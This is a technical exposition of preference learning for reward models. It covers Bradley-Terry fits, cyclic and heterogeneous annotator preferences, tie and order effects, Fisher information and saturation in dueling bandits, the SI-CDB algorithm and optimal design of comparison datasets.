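People may want different things from the same answer. A single θ can then describe a population badly even if every individual fits the model exactly, as the following example shows.

A new prompt has three responses whose embeddings lie on the unit circle, with A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. The annotators form three groups of equal size. Each group has its own θ of length 4, and the three θs point at 30°, 150° and 270°. An annotator's reward for a response is 4 times the cosine of the angle between θ and the embedding. For the first group, the rewards are 3.46 for A, 0 for B and −3.46 for C.

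| Annotators | Ranking | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ at 30° | A, B, C | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| θ at 150° | B, C, A | 0.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| θ at 270° | C, A, B | 97.0% | 0.1% | 97.0% |
| All together | none | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Each group has strong, consistent preferences, but the pooled answers form a cycle. If the developer collects equally many labels on each pair, the best single θ is zero. The three difference vectors A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero, so the three predicted reward gaps also sum to zero. Any θ that improves the predictions for one or two pairs worsens the rest by more. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every duel, even though each group has strong preferences.

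When the model is right, the choice of duels affects only how precise the estimate is, but here it determines which group's ranking the reward model adopts. Suppose the developer collects labels on A against B and on B against C but never compares C with A. The fit reproduces both win rates of 64.7% exactly and predicts that A beats C 77% of the time, but A wins only 35% of those duels. The fitted θ points at 30°, which is the direction of the first group. If the developer omits A against B instead, the fitted θ points towards the second group.

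According to Okahara and colleagues, a maximum-likelihood fit to intransitive preferences converges to the closest available transitive model. They add that for yes-or-no answers, even a balanced design doesn't guarantee that the fit cleanly recovers the part of the preferences that scores can express.

### How a pooled reward can override its annotators

*Linear social choice* is the study of how to combine annotators who each have their own linear reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced the term. Each annotator acts as a voter whose ranking of the responses comes from a personal θ, and the developer needs a rule that turns these rankings into one ranking, which must also come from a linear reward. The paper adapts two requirements from voting theory:

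- Pareto optimality: if every annotator ranks one response above another, the combined ranking does so too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some reward function gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the combined ranking is that ranking.

According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), even an optimally trained linear reward can violate both. The violation of unanimity is more surprising, and a small example shows how it happens. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about accuracy and 40% only about friendliness, and each always picks the response that is better on their own criterion. The developer collects the same number of labels on each of three duels, one per prompt. The difference vectors, with accuracy first and friendliness second, are (1, −0.1), (0.1, −0.5) and (0.01, 0.01). In the first two duels, 60% choose the more accurate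 response. In the third, everyone chooses the first response because it is better on both criteria.

The best fit is about θ = (0.37, −0.64). It gives friendliness a negative weight, although no annotator dislikes it, because that is the only way to predict roughly 60% for both of the first two duels. In the third duel, the fitted reward gap is 0.01 × 0.37 − 0.01 × 0.64 = −0.0027, so the reward model ranks the unanimous favourite below its rival.

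Violating majority consistency is less clearly a fault. The fit that ranks G above F goes against a 51 to 49 majority, but 49 annotators consider F the worst of the three, so a developer might reasonably prefer G. For developers who want both properties, the 2024 paper offers a linear rule based on Copeland's voting method, which counts how many rivals each candidate defeats.

Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. *The Sign Estimator* criticizes the standard approach for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer the first response by a reward gap of 1.5 and 35% prefer the second by a gap of 6. The second response has a higher average reward across annotators, by about 1.1. But the first wins 53% of the duels, because even a very strong preference can't raise the chance of a vote above 100%.

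### What anonymous answers conceal

Labellers with the same values can still disagree, because each answer is noisy. If one response has an 81.8% chance of winning a comparison, two labellers who share θ* will agree on that pair only 70% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish this noise from two other sources of disagreement. Annotators may hold lasting and opposite opinions, or they may have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice.

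Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between a population of identical, noisy annotators, a population split into two firm camps, and a population that doesn't care. All three can produce a 50% win rate, but a developer would average out the noise in the first case, train different models for the two camps in the second, and stop asking about that pair in the third. The researchers also cite a 2025 analysis led by Zhang, which found that disagreement in preference datasets often came from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals rather than annotators' mistakes.

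Asking the same person twice separates noise from lasting disagreement between people. In the example with three groups, two randomly chosen annotators disagree about A and B 45.7% of the time, while one annotator who answers the question twice gives different answers only 4.0% of the time. If everyone had the same θ and A still beat B 64.7% of the time, both figures would be 45.7%. The method requires annotators to answer afresh, because someone who remembers their first answer will tend to repeat it, making noise look like a stable preference.

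A developer who wants a verdict on each pair of responses needs many repeated questions. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee of choosing the right reaction requires about 9,000 of them for one pair with the effect sizes in their simulations. The simulations succeeded with 64 or fewer, alongside 512 ordinary labels, but even that is far more than a project could collect for one pair. A developer would have to estimate the amount of lasting disagreement for whole categories of prompts rather than for each pair.

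*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that pairwise answers alone cannot identify hidden annotator types in general. It assumes an unlimited number of anonymous users who give one pairwise answer each, with a linear reward and a logistic link for every user. In the proof, half the users have weights β and the other half have −β. If a user from the first half picks a response with probability p, a user from the second half picks it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50% for every pair. All values of β therefore produce the same data, including β = 0, where users have no preferences.

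Some populations can't be told apart by their win probabilities, but many others can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider exactly two Bradley-Terry types and at least five items. They prove that the win probabilities for all pairs determine both types' scores, except in special cases that have probability zero when scores are drawn at random. The population split between β and −β is one of those special cases. The theorem assumes that the win probabilities are known exactly, and estimates from ordinary preference data are far from exact.

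Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking users to choose the best of three responses. Suppose half the users assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to three responses, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Each response then wins 50% of its duels against either of the others. In a choice among all three, the first and third responses each win 44% of the time and the second wins 12%, whereas users without preferences would choose each a third of the time. With enough variety in the responses, and under some mild technical conditions, three-way choices identify the full distribution of user weights even if each user answers only once.

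Recording who gave each answer also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without annotator information, no method in a class that covers most practical learning methods can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between users. Pairs of answers from the same person make this estimate possible, even when the two answers concern different prompts. Chidambaram and colleagues use records of who answered to train a separate language model for each type of annotator. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and retraining each type's model on the data weighted by those probabilities. It can then combine the models into one that limits the loss of the worst-served type.

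### Ties and presentation order

The basic model has no outcome for "equally good", so a labeller who sees no difference must still pick one response. This is harmless if the rewards are equal, since the model also predicts 50%. It causes errors when some people have no preference between responses that other people value differently. For example, if the reward gap is 1.5 and 30% of answers are decided by a coin toss, labellers choose the better response 72% of the time instead of 82%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.96.

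Hidden ties can make up a large share of the data. Saravanan and colleagues' formula shows that a response can win 70% of forced choices when only 40% of annotators prefer it and the other 60% have no preference. An option to abstain directly reveals how many annotators have no preference. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties as an outcome. Discarding ties leaves the odds between the other two answers unchanged, but loses the information that the pair was close.

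Presentation order can also affect answers. If labellers favour whichever response they read first, the effect is like adding a bonus to its reward. With a bonus of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.1, a better response that always comes second wins only 40% of its duels, and the fit ranks the pair the wrong way round. Randomising the presentation order corrects the ranking but pulls win rates slightly towards 50%. With the same bonus and a gap of 1.5, for example, the better response's win rate falls from 81.8% to 80.6%.

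A better remedy is to add the bonus to the model as an extra weight on a feature that marks which response came first. The developer then estimates this weight together with θ, which works as long as the order varies independently of the responses' quality. The method assumes that the bonus is the same for every labeller and every pair.

### What replaces the best response

If no single reward exists, "the best response" needs another definition. Voting theory has several, and Wu and colleagues list those used in dueling bandit research. The table applies them to the example of F, G and H and to the cycle of A, B and C.

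| Winner | Definition | F, G, H | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other response more than half the time | F | None |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other responses | F | Three-way tie |
| Borda | Has the highest average win rate against the others | G | Three-way tie |
| Von Neumann | A random mixture that wins at least half its duels against any opponent | F alone | Each with probability 1/3 |

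Under the Bradley-Terry model, all four definitions select the response with the highest reward if no two responses tie for it, so the choice between them matters only when human answers don't follow the model.

A Condorcet winner has the clearest claim to being the best response, but it may not exist. A Borda winner always exists, although several responses may tie. The usual fit also selects the Borda winner, since a Bradley-Terry model with free scores and equally many labels per pair ranks responses by their average win rate. However, the Borda winner depends on which other candidates are included. Without H, F beats G by 51% to 49% and is the Borda winner. Adding H makes G the Borda winner, even though preferences between F and G haven't changed. In preference-data collection, the language model generates the candidates, so the sampling temperature can influence which response counts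 as best.

The von Neumann winner, which Dudík and colleagues used as their target, avoids this problem and always exists, but it may require the chatbot to randomize. In the cycle of A, B and C, each user would receive one of the three responses at random, and a third of users would get the one they like least.

### The price of the Borda winner

Finding a Borda winner can be reduced to an ordinary bandit problem, because a response's results against random opponents estimate its average win rate. Wu and colleagues show that the problem is harder when regret counts both responses in each duel, since random opponents are often poor responses.

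"Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits" assumes that the learner knows a feature vector for each pair of arms and that the win probability depends on a linear function of those features. This model includes Saha's linear model as a special case and also allows cyclic preferences. The paper proves that worst-case cumulative regret grows at least like d^(2/3)T^(2/3) and gives an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate. At this rate, halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times under a linear reward, where regret grows like √T.

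The proof uses a set of good arms and a set of bad ones. The good arms tie with one another, and each beats the bad arms about 75% of the time, with small differences in this win rate that identify the best arm. The learner can find the best arm only by duelling good arms against bad ones, and each of those duels adds regret. Finding the best arm no longer conflicts with keeping regret low if the developer counts only simple regret.

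### Bilinear preferences

Preference datasets normally come with an embedding for each response, not for each pair. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that allows cycles and needs only the separate embeddings. With the logistic link, it is

P(y beats y′) = σ(ψ(x, y)ᵀ Θ ψ(x, y′)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition makes the expression change sign when the two responses swap places, so the two probabilities still add up to one. If the embedding has a coordinate that always equals 1, the linear reward is a special case.

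In the cycle of A, B and C, the matrix with rows (0, 0.70) and (−0.70, 0) predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 64.7%. It reproduces the pooled answers that no single θ could fit. But the fit doesn't show that those answers came from three groups, since the matrix would fit equally well if every annotator had the same cyclic preferences.

The extra flexibility requires more data. With 1,000 coordinates, a linear reward has 1,000 unknown weights, while an unrestricted Θ has 499,500. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the rank of Θ, which roughly means that only a few independent patterns of comparison matter. A Θ of rank two, the lowest nonzero rank, has 1,997 free parameters.

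Lee and colleagues' learner searches for a Nash equilibrium rather than a best response. Two players each choose a policy for generating responses, and the annotators decide whose response wins. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies. Without a penalty term, an equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner. Lee and colleagues add the kind of penalty RLHF uses to keep the tuned model close to its starting point, and they show that many penalties besides the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence allow fast learning.

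One of their algorithms plays the equilibrium of the current estimate. Its regret over T rounds grows only like (log T)², but the bound also contains a factor of d⁴, which is 10¹² for 1,000 coordinates. Their second algorithm, meant for high-dimensional embeddings, explores first and then commits to a policy. Its bound depends on the rank of Θ instead of d, apart from a constant that measures how well the available responses cover the embedding space.

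## How much one comparison reveals

If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, a label is useful to the extent that it narrows down θ*. Labels on nearly identical responses narrow it down very little, and so do labels on pairs whose winner was already clear. How much a label narrows down θ* follows from how the learner fits θ to the labels.

### Fitting the weights to the answers

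The usual method is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the θ that makes the recorded answers most probable. Write b_s for the difference vector of duel s, and let o_s be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The learner maximizes

Σ_s [o_s log σ(⟨θ, b_s⟩) + (1 − o_s) log σ(−⟨θ, b_s⟩)] − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that θ gives to all the answers together. The last term is regularization, a penalty on long θ whose strength is λ. As Scheid and colleagues show, the gradient of the whole expression has a simple form:

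Σ_s (o_s − p_s) b_s − λθ, where p_s = σ(⟨θ, b_s⟩).

Each duel pushes θ along its difference vector b, which is multiplied by the observed answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. In the running example, the duel of A against C has b = (0.8, −0.1). At θ = (0, 0), A's predicted chance of winning is 50%, so a win for A pushes θ by 0.5b = (0.4, −0.05). At the true weights (2, 1), A's predicted chance is 81.8%, and the same win pushes θ by only 0.182b. A win for C would push θ by 0.818b in the opposite direction, but it happens only 18.2% of the time, so the pushes cancel on average at the true weights. The estimate θ̂ is the point where the pushes from the actual answers and the penalty sum to zero, and there is only one such point when λ is positive.

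Without the penalty, a finite estimate may not exist. Suppose a developer has three labels: A beat C, B beat C, and D beat E. The weights (2, 1) predict all three winners, (4, 2) give those winners higher probability, and (200, 100) give them higher probability still, so the likelihood keeps rising and no finite θ maximizes it. Statisticians call this separation, and it can occur even though the three difference vectors span both dimensions. Li and Xu show that a finite estimate exists with high probability once the number of labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the chosen duels.

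Regularization always gives a finite estimate, but it can't supply the missing information. If A wins all ten of its duels against C, λ = 1 gives a fitted reward gap of 1.3 and predicts that A wins 79% of the time, while λ = 0.01 gives a gap of 4.9 and predicts 99%. Li and Xu make the same point about Firth's correction, another penalty that guarantees a finite estimate. While the answers remain separated, the strength of the penalty largely determines how large the estimate is.

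### The confidence ellipsoid

The design matrix records which directions the duels have covered:

V = λI + Σ_s b_s b_sᵀ.

Scheid and colleagues use it to bound the error of the estimate. If the fit is longer than the limit of 1 that they set for θ*, they replace it with the θ of permitted length whose predictions come closest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ β.

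For λ = 1 and t duels, their β is about 20[√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + 4t/d)) + 1]. The values of θ* that satisfy the inequality form a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions that many duels have covered and wide in others. For any duel with difference vector b, labelled or not, the error in the predicted reward gap is at most β times the width √(bᵀV⁻¹b).

The table gives this width for three duels in the running example, with λ = 1 and two ways of spending 100 labels.

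| Labels | Width for A against B | Width for A against C | Width for D against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on A against C | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 on A against C, 50 on A against B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Splitting the budget makes the prediction for A against C slightly worse and the other two much better. It halves the width for D against E, even though neither allocation includes a label on that pair. D-optimal designs minimize the volume of such an ellipsoid, and G-optimal designs minimize its largest width over the candidate duels.

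The shape of the ellipsoid is more useful than its stated size. With two features, 100 labels and 95% confidence, β is about 100. Even the smallest width in the table then allows an error of 6 in a reward gap, but the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues already limit every gap to 2.

Another limitation of V is that it depends only on the difference vectors, so a label on a pair whose winner is obvious counts as much as a label on an uncertain pair with the same b.

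### The Fisher information of one duel

Fisher information corrects this. It measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with θ, and for a single duel it takes two steps to derive. The gradient for one answer is (o − p)b. The Fisher information matrix is the expected value of this gradient times its own transpose:

E[(o − p)²] b bᵀ = p(1 − p) b bᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p. It also equals σ′(u), the slope of the link function at the reward gap u = ⟨θ*, b⟩. Where the link function is steep, a small change in the gap noticeably changes the win rate.

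The information from a duel therefore depends on the direction of b, its length, and how uncertain the answer is. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, read the formula the same way and conclude that good comparisons should cover varied differences in the embedding while avoiding win probabilities close to 0 or 1. The table applies the formula to the four duels of the running example. The last column shows how much information one label gives about θ* along the duel's own direction, which is the squared length times the variance.

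| Duel | Length of b | Variance of the answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.58 | 0.249 | 0.085 |
| A against C | 0.81 | 0.149 | 0.097 |
| B against C | 0.64 | 0.159 | 0.065 |
| D against E | 0.22 | 0.235 | 0.012 |

The answer to D against E is uncertain, but its b is short, so a label on it gives about an eighth as much information as a label on A against C. Labels on A against B and A against C give similar amounts of information because one comparison has a more uncertain answer and the other has a longer b. Their b vectors also point in different directions, which is why the split budget did so well.

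The information from independent duels adds up. With many labels, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around θ*, and its covariance matrix is the inverse of the total information. For example, after 100 labels on A against C, the fitted gap, whose true value is 1.5, has a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.149) = 0.26. According to Li and Xu, no locally unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance. Their lower bounds for finite numbers of labels depend on the chosen duels in nearly the same way, so the matrix is a sound guide to choosing duels even when the normal approximation is rough.

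### The most informative reward gap

Suppose a developer can change how much two responses differ, but they always differ in the same respect. Then b keeps its direction, and the reward gap u grows in proportion to the length of b. A longer b makes the comparison more informative while the answer remains uncertain, but the answer becomes more predictable as the gap grows.

The information along that direction is proportional to u²σ′(u). The second derivative of the logistic function is −σ′(u) tanh(u/2), so the slope of u²σ′(u) is

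uσ′(u)[2 − u tanh(u/2)].

The derivative is zero where u tanh(u/2) = 2, which gives a gap of about 2.4. At that gap the better response wins about 92% of the time. The next table compares other gaps with this peak. Its last column gives the number of labels needed to bring the standard error of the fitted gap down to 10% of the gap, calculated with the large-sample formula.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information, relative to the peak | Labels for a 10% standard error |
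|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.6% | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 45% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 100% | 228 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1% | 22,000 |

Near-duplicates and obvious mismatches both make uninformative comparisons. When two drafts differ by a comma, the labels are like coin tosses, and even thousands of them show little about such a small difference. At a gap of 10, the worse response would win only about one in 22,000 duels, so nearly every label repeats what the developer already knew. Shen and colleagues compare such duels to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either. The link flattens at large gaps, which is called saturation.

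The peak at 92% applies when the direction of b is fixed and the developer can change only its length. If the length is fixed and the developer can change only the direction, only p(1 − p) varies, and a 50% duel is best because the answer is most uncertain there. When the direction is fixed, a 50% duel requires b to be zero, unless the features cancel in that direction. For example, with θ* = (2, 1), a response that gains one unit of accuracy and loses two of friendliness has a 50% chance of beating its rival, however long b is. In that direction, a longer b is always better, so there is no peak.

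The predicted win rate therefore does not determine how informative a duel is. A against B has a gap of 0.1, as would a duel with b = (0.04, 0.02), but a label on A against B carries about 170 times as much information because its difference vector is 13 times as long. A rule that selects near-ties by win rate alone would rank these duels equally, and a rule that selects the largest predicted quality gaps is limited by saturation. Scheid and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two of the best responses, which lie close together in the embedding space. Comparing them provides little information, and comparing one of them with a worse response that lies further away provides more.

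The exact gap at which a label is most informative depends on the logistic link. If labellers answer 10% of duels at random, that gap falls to about 2.0, and a label at a gap of 5 provides only a tenth of the information it would provide if labellers were attentive, because occasional wins for a much worse response then mostly reflect inattention.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer needs to know θ* to choose the best duels, but the duels are meant to reveal θ*. A design that maximizes Fisher information is therefore only locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed value of θ*. Shen and colleagues replace p with the current reward model's prediction, p̂. Moderate errors in p̂ are tolerable. If the model's rewards are all half their true size, duels chosen for a predicted gap of 2.4 have a true gap of 4.8 and carry 42% of the maximum information. If the rewards are twice their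 true size, the true gap is 1.2 and the duels carry 58%.

The alternative is to leave out p(1 − p) and use V. This makes little difference when all the gaps are small. With Scheid and colleagues' gap limit of 2, p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25 for every duel. If gaps can reach 10, it can vary by a factor of more than 5,000.

### How saturation enters regret bounds

Theorists summarize the worst saturation in a problem with a constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(u) over all possible reward gaps. (The analysis of neural dueling bandits uses κ for the smallest slope instead, which is why it divides by κ.) For the logistic link,

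1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u),

so κ grows exponentially with the largest gap. It is about 9.5 for a gap of 2, 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. It is also the number of labels at that gap that would bring the standard error of the fitted gap down to 1.

Much of the work on κ concerns logistic bandits, in which the learner chooses one arm per round and receives a yes-or-no reward such as a click. Estimation uses the same mathematics, with the arm's features in place of b. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) point out that κ is normally large in practice. If users click on an item once in a thousand views, κ is already about 1,000.

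The factor enters the older proofs when they convert errors in predicted answers into errors in θ. Leaving the penalty aside, the pushes cancel at θ̂, which gives

Σ_s (p̂_s − p*_s) b_s = Σ_s (o_s − p*_s) b_s.

Here p̂_s and p*_s are the win probabilities under θ̂ and θ*. The right-hand side is only noise in the answers. The left-hand side equals G(θ̂ − θ*), where G is the sum of the matrices b_s b_sᵀ, each multiplied by the link function's average slope between the true and fitted gaps. The older proofs replace each slope with the smallest possible one, 1/κ. They therefore allow the error in θ to be κ times as large as it would be with slopes of 1. The learner's exploration bonus can also be κ times as large, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

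This bound is far too loose if only a few duels are saturated. One possible pair with a gap of 10 multiplies the bound by 22,000, even if the learner never chooses that pair.

### Using the slope at each duel

Faury and colleagues keep the actual slopes. They replace V with

H(θ) = λI + Σ_s σ′(⟨θ, b_s⟩) b_s b_sᵀ,

which is the Fisher information of all the duels plus the penalty. Saturated duels now count for little, and uncertain ones count in full. The noise has the same weights, because the variance of each answer is σ′ at the true gap. Faury and colleagues prove a new concentration inequality that uses this match, so the bound on the noise no longer contains κ.

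The true slopes are unknown, but the learner can estimate them because the slope of the logistic function changes gradually. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) gives the standard bound on this change, known as self-concordance control. The slopes at two gaps differ by at most a factor of e raised to the distance between the gaps. An estimate of a gap that is accurate to within 0.1 therefore gives the slope there to within about 11%.

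The table shows how the bounds on cumulative regret for logistic bandits have improved, with logarithmic factors omitted. The constant κ* is the counterpart of κ for only the best arms.

| Algorithm | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
| GLM-UCB (2010) | κd√T |
| Logistic-UCB-1 (2020) | d√(κT) |
| Logistic-UCB-2 (2020) | d√T + κd² |
| ada-OFU-ECOLog (2022) | d√(T/κ*) |

Faury and colleagues introduced the two algorithms from 2020. In the bound for Logistic-UCB-2, κ no longer multiplies √T, so its share of the regret vanishes as T grows. This can be slow, though. With 10 features and κ = 150, the term κd² is larger than d√T until about 2.25 million rounds. Bae and Lee (2026) extend the improvement to neural networks in *Neural Logistic Bandits*. Their bounds are d̃√(κT) and d̃√(T/κ*), where d̃ is the effective dimension, compared with κd̃√T for the earlier neural bound.

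Part of the argument for logistic bandits does not apply to duels. Faury and colleagues observe that a flat link makes θ* hard to learn but also keeps the regret from mistakes small, since two arms with click rates of 99.3% and 99.99% are almost equally good. Dueling bandits usually measure regret in rewards, not in probabilities, so a response 5 units worse than the best adds 5 units of regret even when its win rate reveals little about the size of the gap.

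### SI-CDB

Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) solve this problem in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* by considering both responses in each duel. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works with any known class of reward functions that contains the true one, r*. The functions take values between −B and B, so the gap between two responses' rewards can reach 2B. In each round, with prompt x, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

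1. It finds the reward function r₁ in the class that makes all past answers most probable.
2. It picks the first arm greedily, as the response a with the highest reward under r₁.
3. It forms a confidence set of all reward functions that explain the past answers almost as well as r₁.
4. It chooses the opponent b and a reward function r₂ from the confidence set together, so as to maximize J(b, r) = 2r(x, b) − r₁(x, b) − 2r(x, a).
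5. It requests a label for a against b and adds the answer to the data.

In these steps b stands for a response, not for a difference vector. Up to a term that is the same for every opponent, J equals

r₁(x, b) + 2{[r₁(x, a) − r₁(x, b)] − [r(x, a) − r(x, b)]}.

The first part favours opponents with a high estimated reward. The part in braces makes the choice optimistic by favouring opponents that might do much better against a than r₁ predicts, according to some reward function that still fits the data.

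With a linear reward and an ellipsoid as the confidence set, an opponent's score is its estimated reward plus twice the ellipsoid's radius times the width of the duel. Suppose the radius is 1, the estimate is exactly (2, 1), and the learner has spent 100 labels on A against C. A is the greedy choice. As opponents, B scores 1.8 + 2 × 0.46 = 2.72, C scores 0.4 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.6, and A itself scores 1.9. The learner picks B, whose estimated reward is close to A's and whose duel with A is the most uncertain. Once the width for A against B falls below 0.05, A scores highest as its own opponent, and a paid label comparing A with itself would be wasted.

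The coefficients 2, −1 and −2 in J make the proof work. The two-arm regret R of a round is the sum of the rewards that a and b each lose compared with the best response a*. If the confidence set contains r*, the learner could have chosen a* and r* in step 4, so J(a*, r*) is at most J(b, r₂). Also, r₁ rates a at least as highly as a*. Combining these two facts gives

R ≤ e₁ + 2e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of r₁ and r₂ in the reward gap between a and b. The unknown best response has dropped out, and only errors on the duel that the labeller actually judged remain.

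Zhang and colleagues then divide the rounds by whether both errors are below a threshold ε, which they use only in the proof, not in the algorithm.

- In rounds with small errors, R is at most 3ε. Both responses are then close to the best, so the true gap between them is also at most 3ε and the estimated gaps are at most 4ε. The link is steep there, and the duel cannot be saturated. These rounds produce the part of the regret that grows like √T, and the slope in that part is σ′(4ε) instead of 1/κ.
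- In rounds with large errors, the duel may be saturated. But r₁ and r₂ must both fit the earlier answers, and they can fail badly on a new duel only a limited number of times. The bound on the number of such rounds contains κ but grows only logarithmically with T, and each of them costs at most 4B.

Zhang and colleagues count the large errors using a localized eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of duels in which, at each duel, some reward function fits all the earlier duels but predicts the current one badly.

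The argument depends on counting the regret of both responses. If only a's regret counted, the learner could choose the best response as a every time, pair it with a terrible opponent, and learn almost nothing from the answers. Controlling both arms is therefore useful even for a developer who only cares about the quality of a.

For a linear reward, ignoring logarithmic factors, the resulting bound is

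d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

The leading term of the new method's regret bound has no exponential dependence on B. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 algorithm by Di and colleagues had already achieved regret of dB^(3/2)√T for linear duels, so the new method improves the dependence on B and extends the result to other reward classes.

The second term makes the guarantee very weak for realistic amounts of data. With 10 features and gaps of up to 5, it is about 14 million, and the leading term overtakes it only after about 800 billion rounds. With gaps of up to 2, the leading term overtakes it after about 800,000 rounds, still more labels than a typical preference dataset holds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but it takes a lot of computation, because each round requires a new fit and a joint search over responses and reward functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations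 based on gradient steps that need less computation, but their guarantee assumes that the learner solves both the fit and the search exactly.

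## Choosing the whole dataset before any answer arrives

SI-CDB needs the answer to each duel before it can choose the next one. A developer who sends thousands of pairs to labellers at once has no answers yet, but does have the embeddings. These are enough to compute the design matrix V for any proposed set of duels, and V gives the width of every reward gap. The developer can therefore compare two possible datasets before paying for either.

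### Judging only the final recommendation

To compare datasets, the developer needs a measure of success. Scheid and colleagues use simple regret. Write y*(x) for the response to prompt x with the highest reward, and ŷ(x) for the response that the learner recommends once all T labels are in. Then

simple regret = max over x of [r(x, y*(x)) − r(x, ŷ(x))].

In the running example, a learner that recommends B for Prompt 1 and E for Prompt 2 loses 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so its simple regret is 0.5, the larger of the two. The formula doesn't include the duels, so comparing two terrible responses uses up a label but adds no regret.

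Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a bound on cumulative regret does not guarantee that the learner's last policy is good, so they analyse cumulative regret and the quality of the last policy separately.

Best-arm identification is a stricter goal than low simple regret. It means maximizing the probability of recommending the best response, so recommending B instead of A is as much a failure as recommending C. If a developer splits the labels equally among the three pairs of Prompt 1, it takes about 2,500 labels to have a 95% chance of ranking A above B. If the reward gap between A and B were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take around 250,000 labels, even though choosing B would lower the reward by only 0.01. Scheid and colleagues reject best-arm identification as a goal because the gap between two responses can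 be arbitrarily small.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A design π gives each candidate pair a share π(b) of the labels, and the shares add up to one. Its design matrix per label is

V(π) = Σ π(b) b bᵀ,

where the sum runs over the difference vectors of all candidate pairs. Two criteria for a good design are common:

- A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of V(π), which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.
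- A G-optimal design minimizes g(π), the largest value of bᵀV(π)⁻¹b over all candidate pairs. This value is the squared width of the least certain reward gap, for a single label.

The G-criterion is closer to what the developer wants, because simple regret depends on the worst error in a reward gap, but the D-criterion is easier to optimize. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 shows that if the difference vectors span all d dimensions, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, so the developer can optimize the D-criterion and get a G-optimal design too. The largest squared width of such a design is d, and at least one such design uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs.

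Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, prove a more general version. In outline, the average squared width of the pairs, weighted by their shares π(b), is always d, so the largest squared width is at least d. The squared width of a pair is the rate at which log det V(π) rises as that pair gains weight. If some pair had a squared width above d, shifting labels to it would increase the determinant. A D-optimal design already maximizes the determinant, so none of its squared widths can exceed d.

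With T labels, every squared width is therefore at most d/T. Adding more prompts or responses doesn't change this bound, as long as the embedding keeps the same number of coordinates.

### ODPO step by step

Scheid and colleagues turn the theorem into a procedure for preference data called ODPO, short for optimal design for preference optimization.

1. ODPO embeds every response and forms the difference vector of every pair that shares a prompt. For the developer with 10,000 prompts and 12 responses to each, this gives 660,000 pairs.
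2. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find shares whose largest squared width is at most (1 + ε)d, for a chosen tolerance ε.
3. It multiplies each share by T and rounds up to get the number of labels for each pair.
4. Labellers judge all the pairs, in any order.
5. It fits θ once, by regularized maximum likelihood, and recommends the response with the highest fitted reward for each prompt.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm repeatedly finds the pair with the largest squared width and moves some weight to it from all the others. In the running example, suppose it starts with a quarter of the labels on each of the four pairs. The squared widths are then 2.65 for A against B, 2.59 for A against C, 2.51 for B against C and 0.25 for D against E. The algorithm picks A against B and moves the amount of weight that increases the determinant the most. This raises the share of A against B to 40% and lowers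 each of the others to 20%. A against B is now the best covered pair of Prompt 1, so the next step picks a different one. D against E never has the largest squared width, so its share shrinks at every step.

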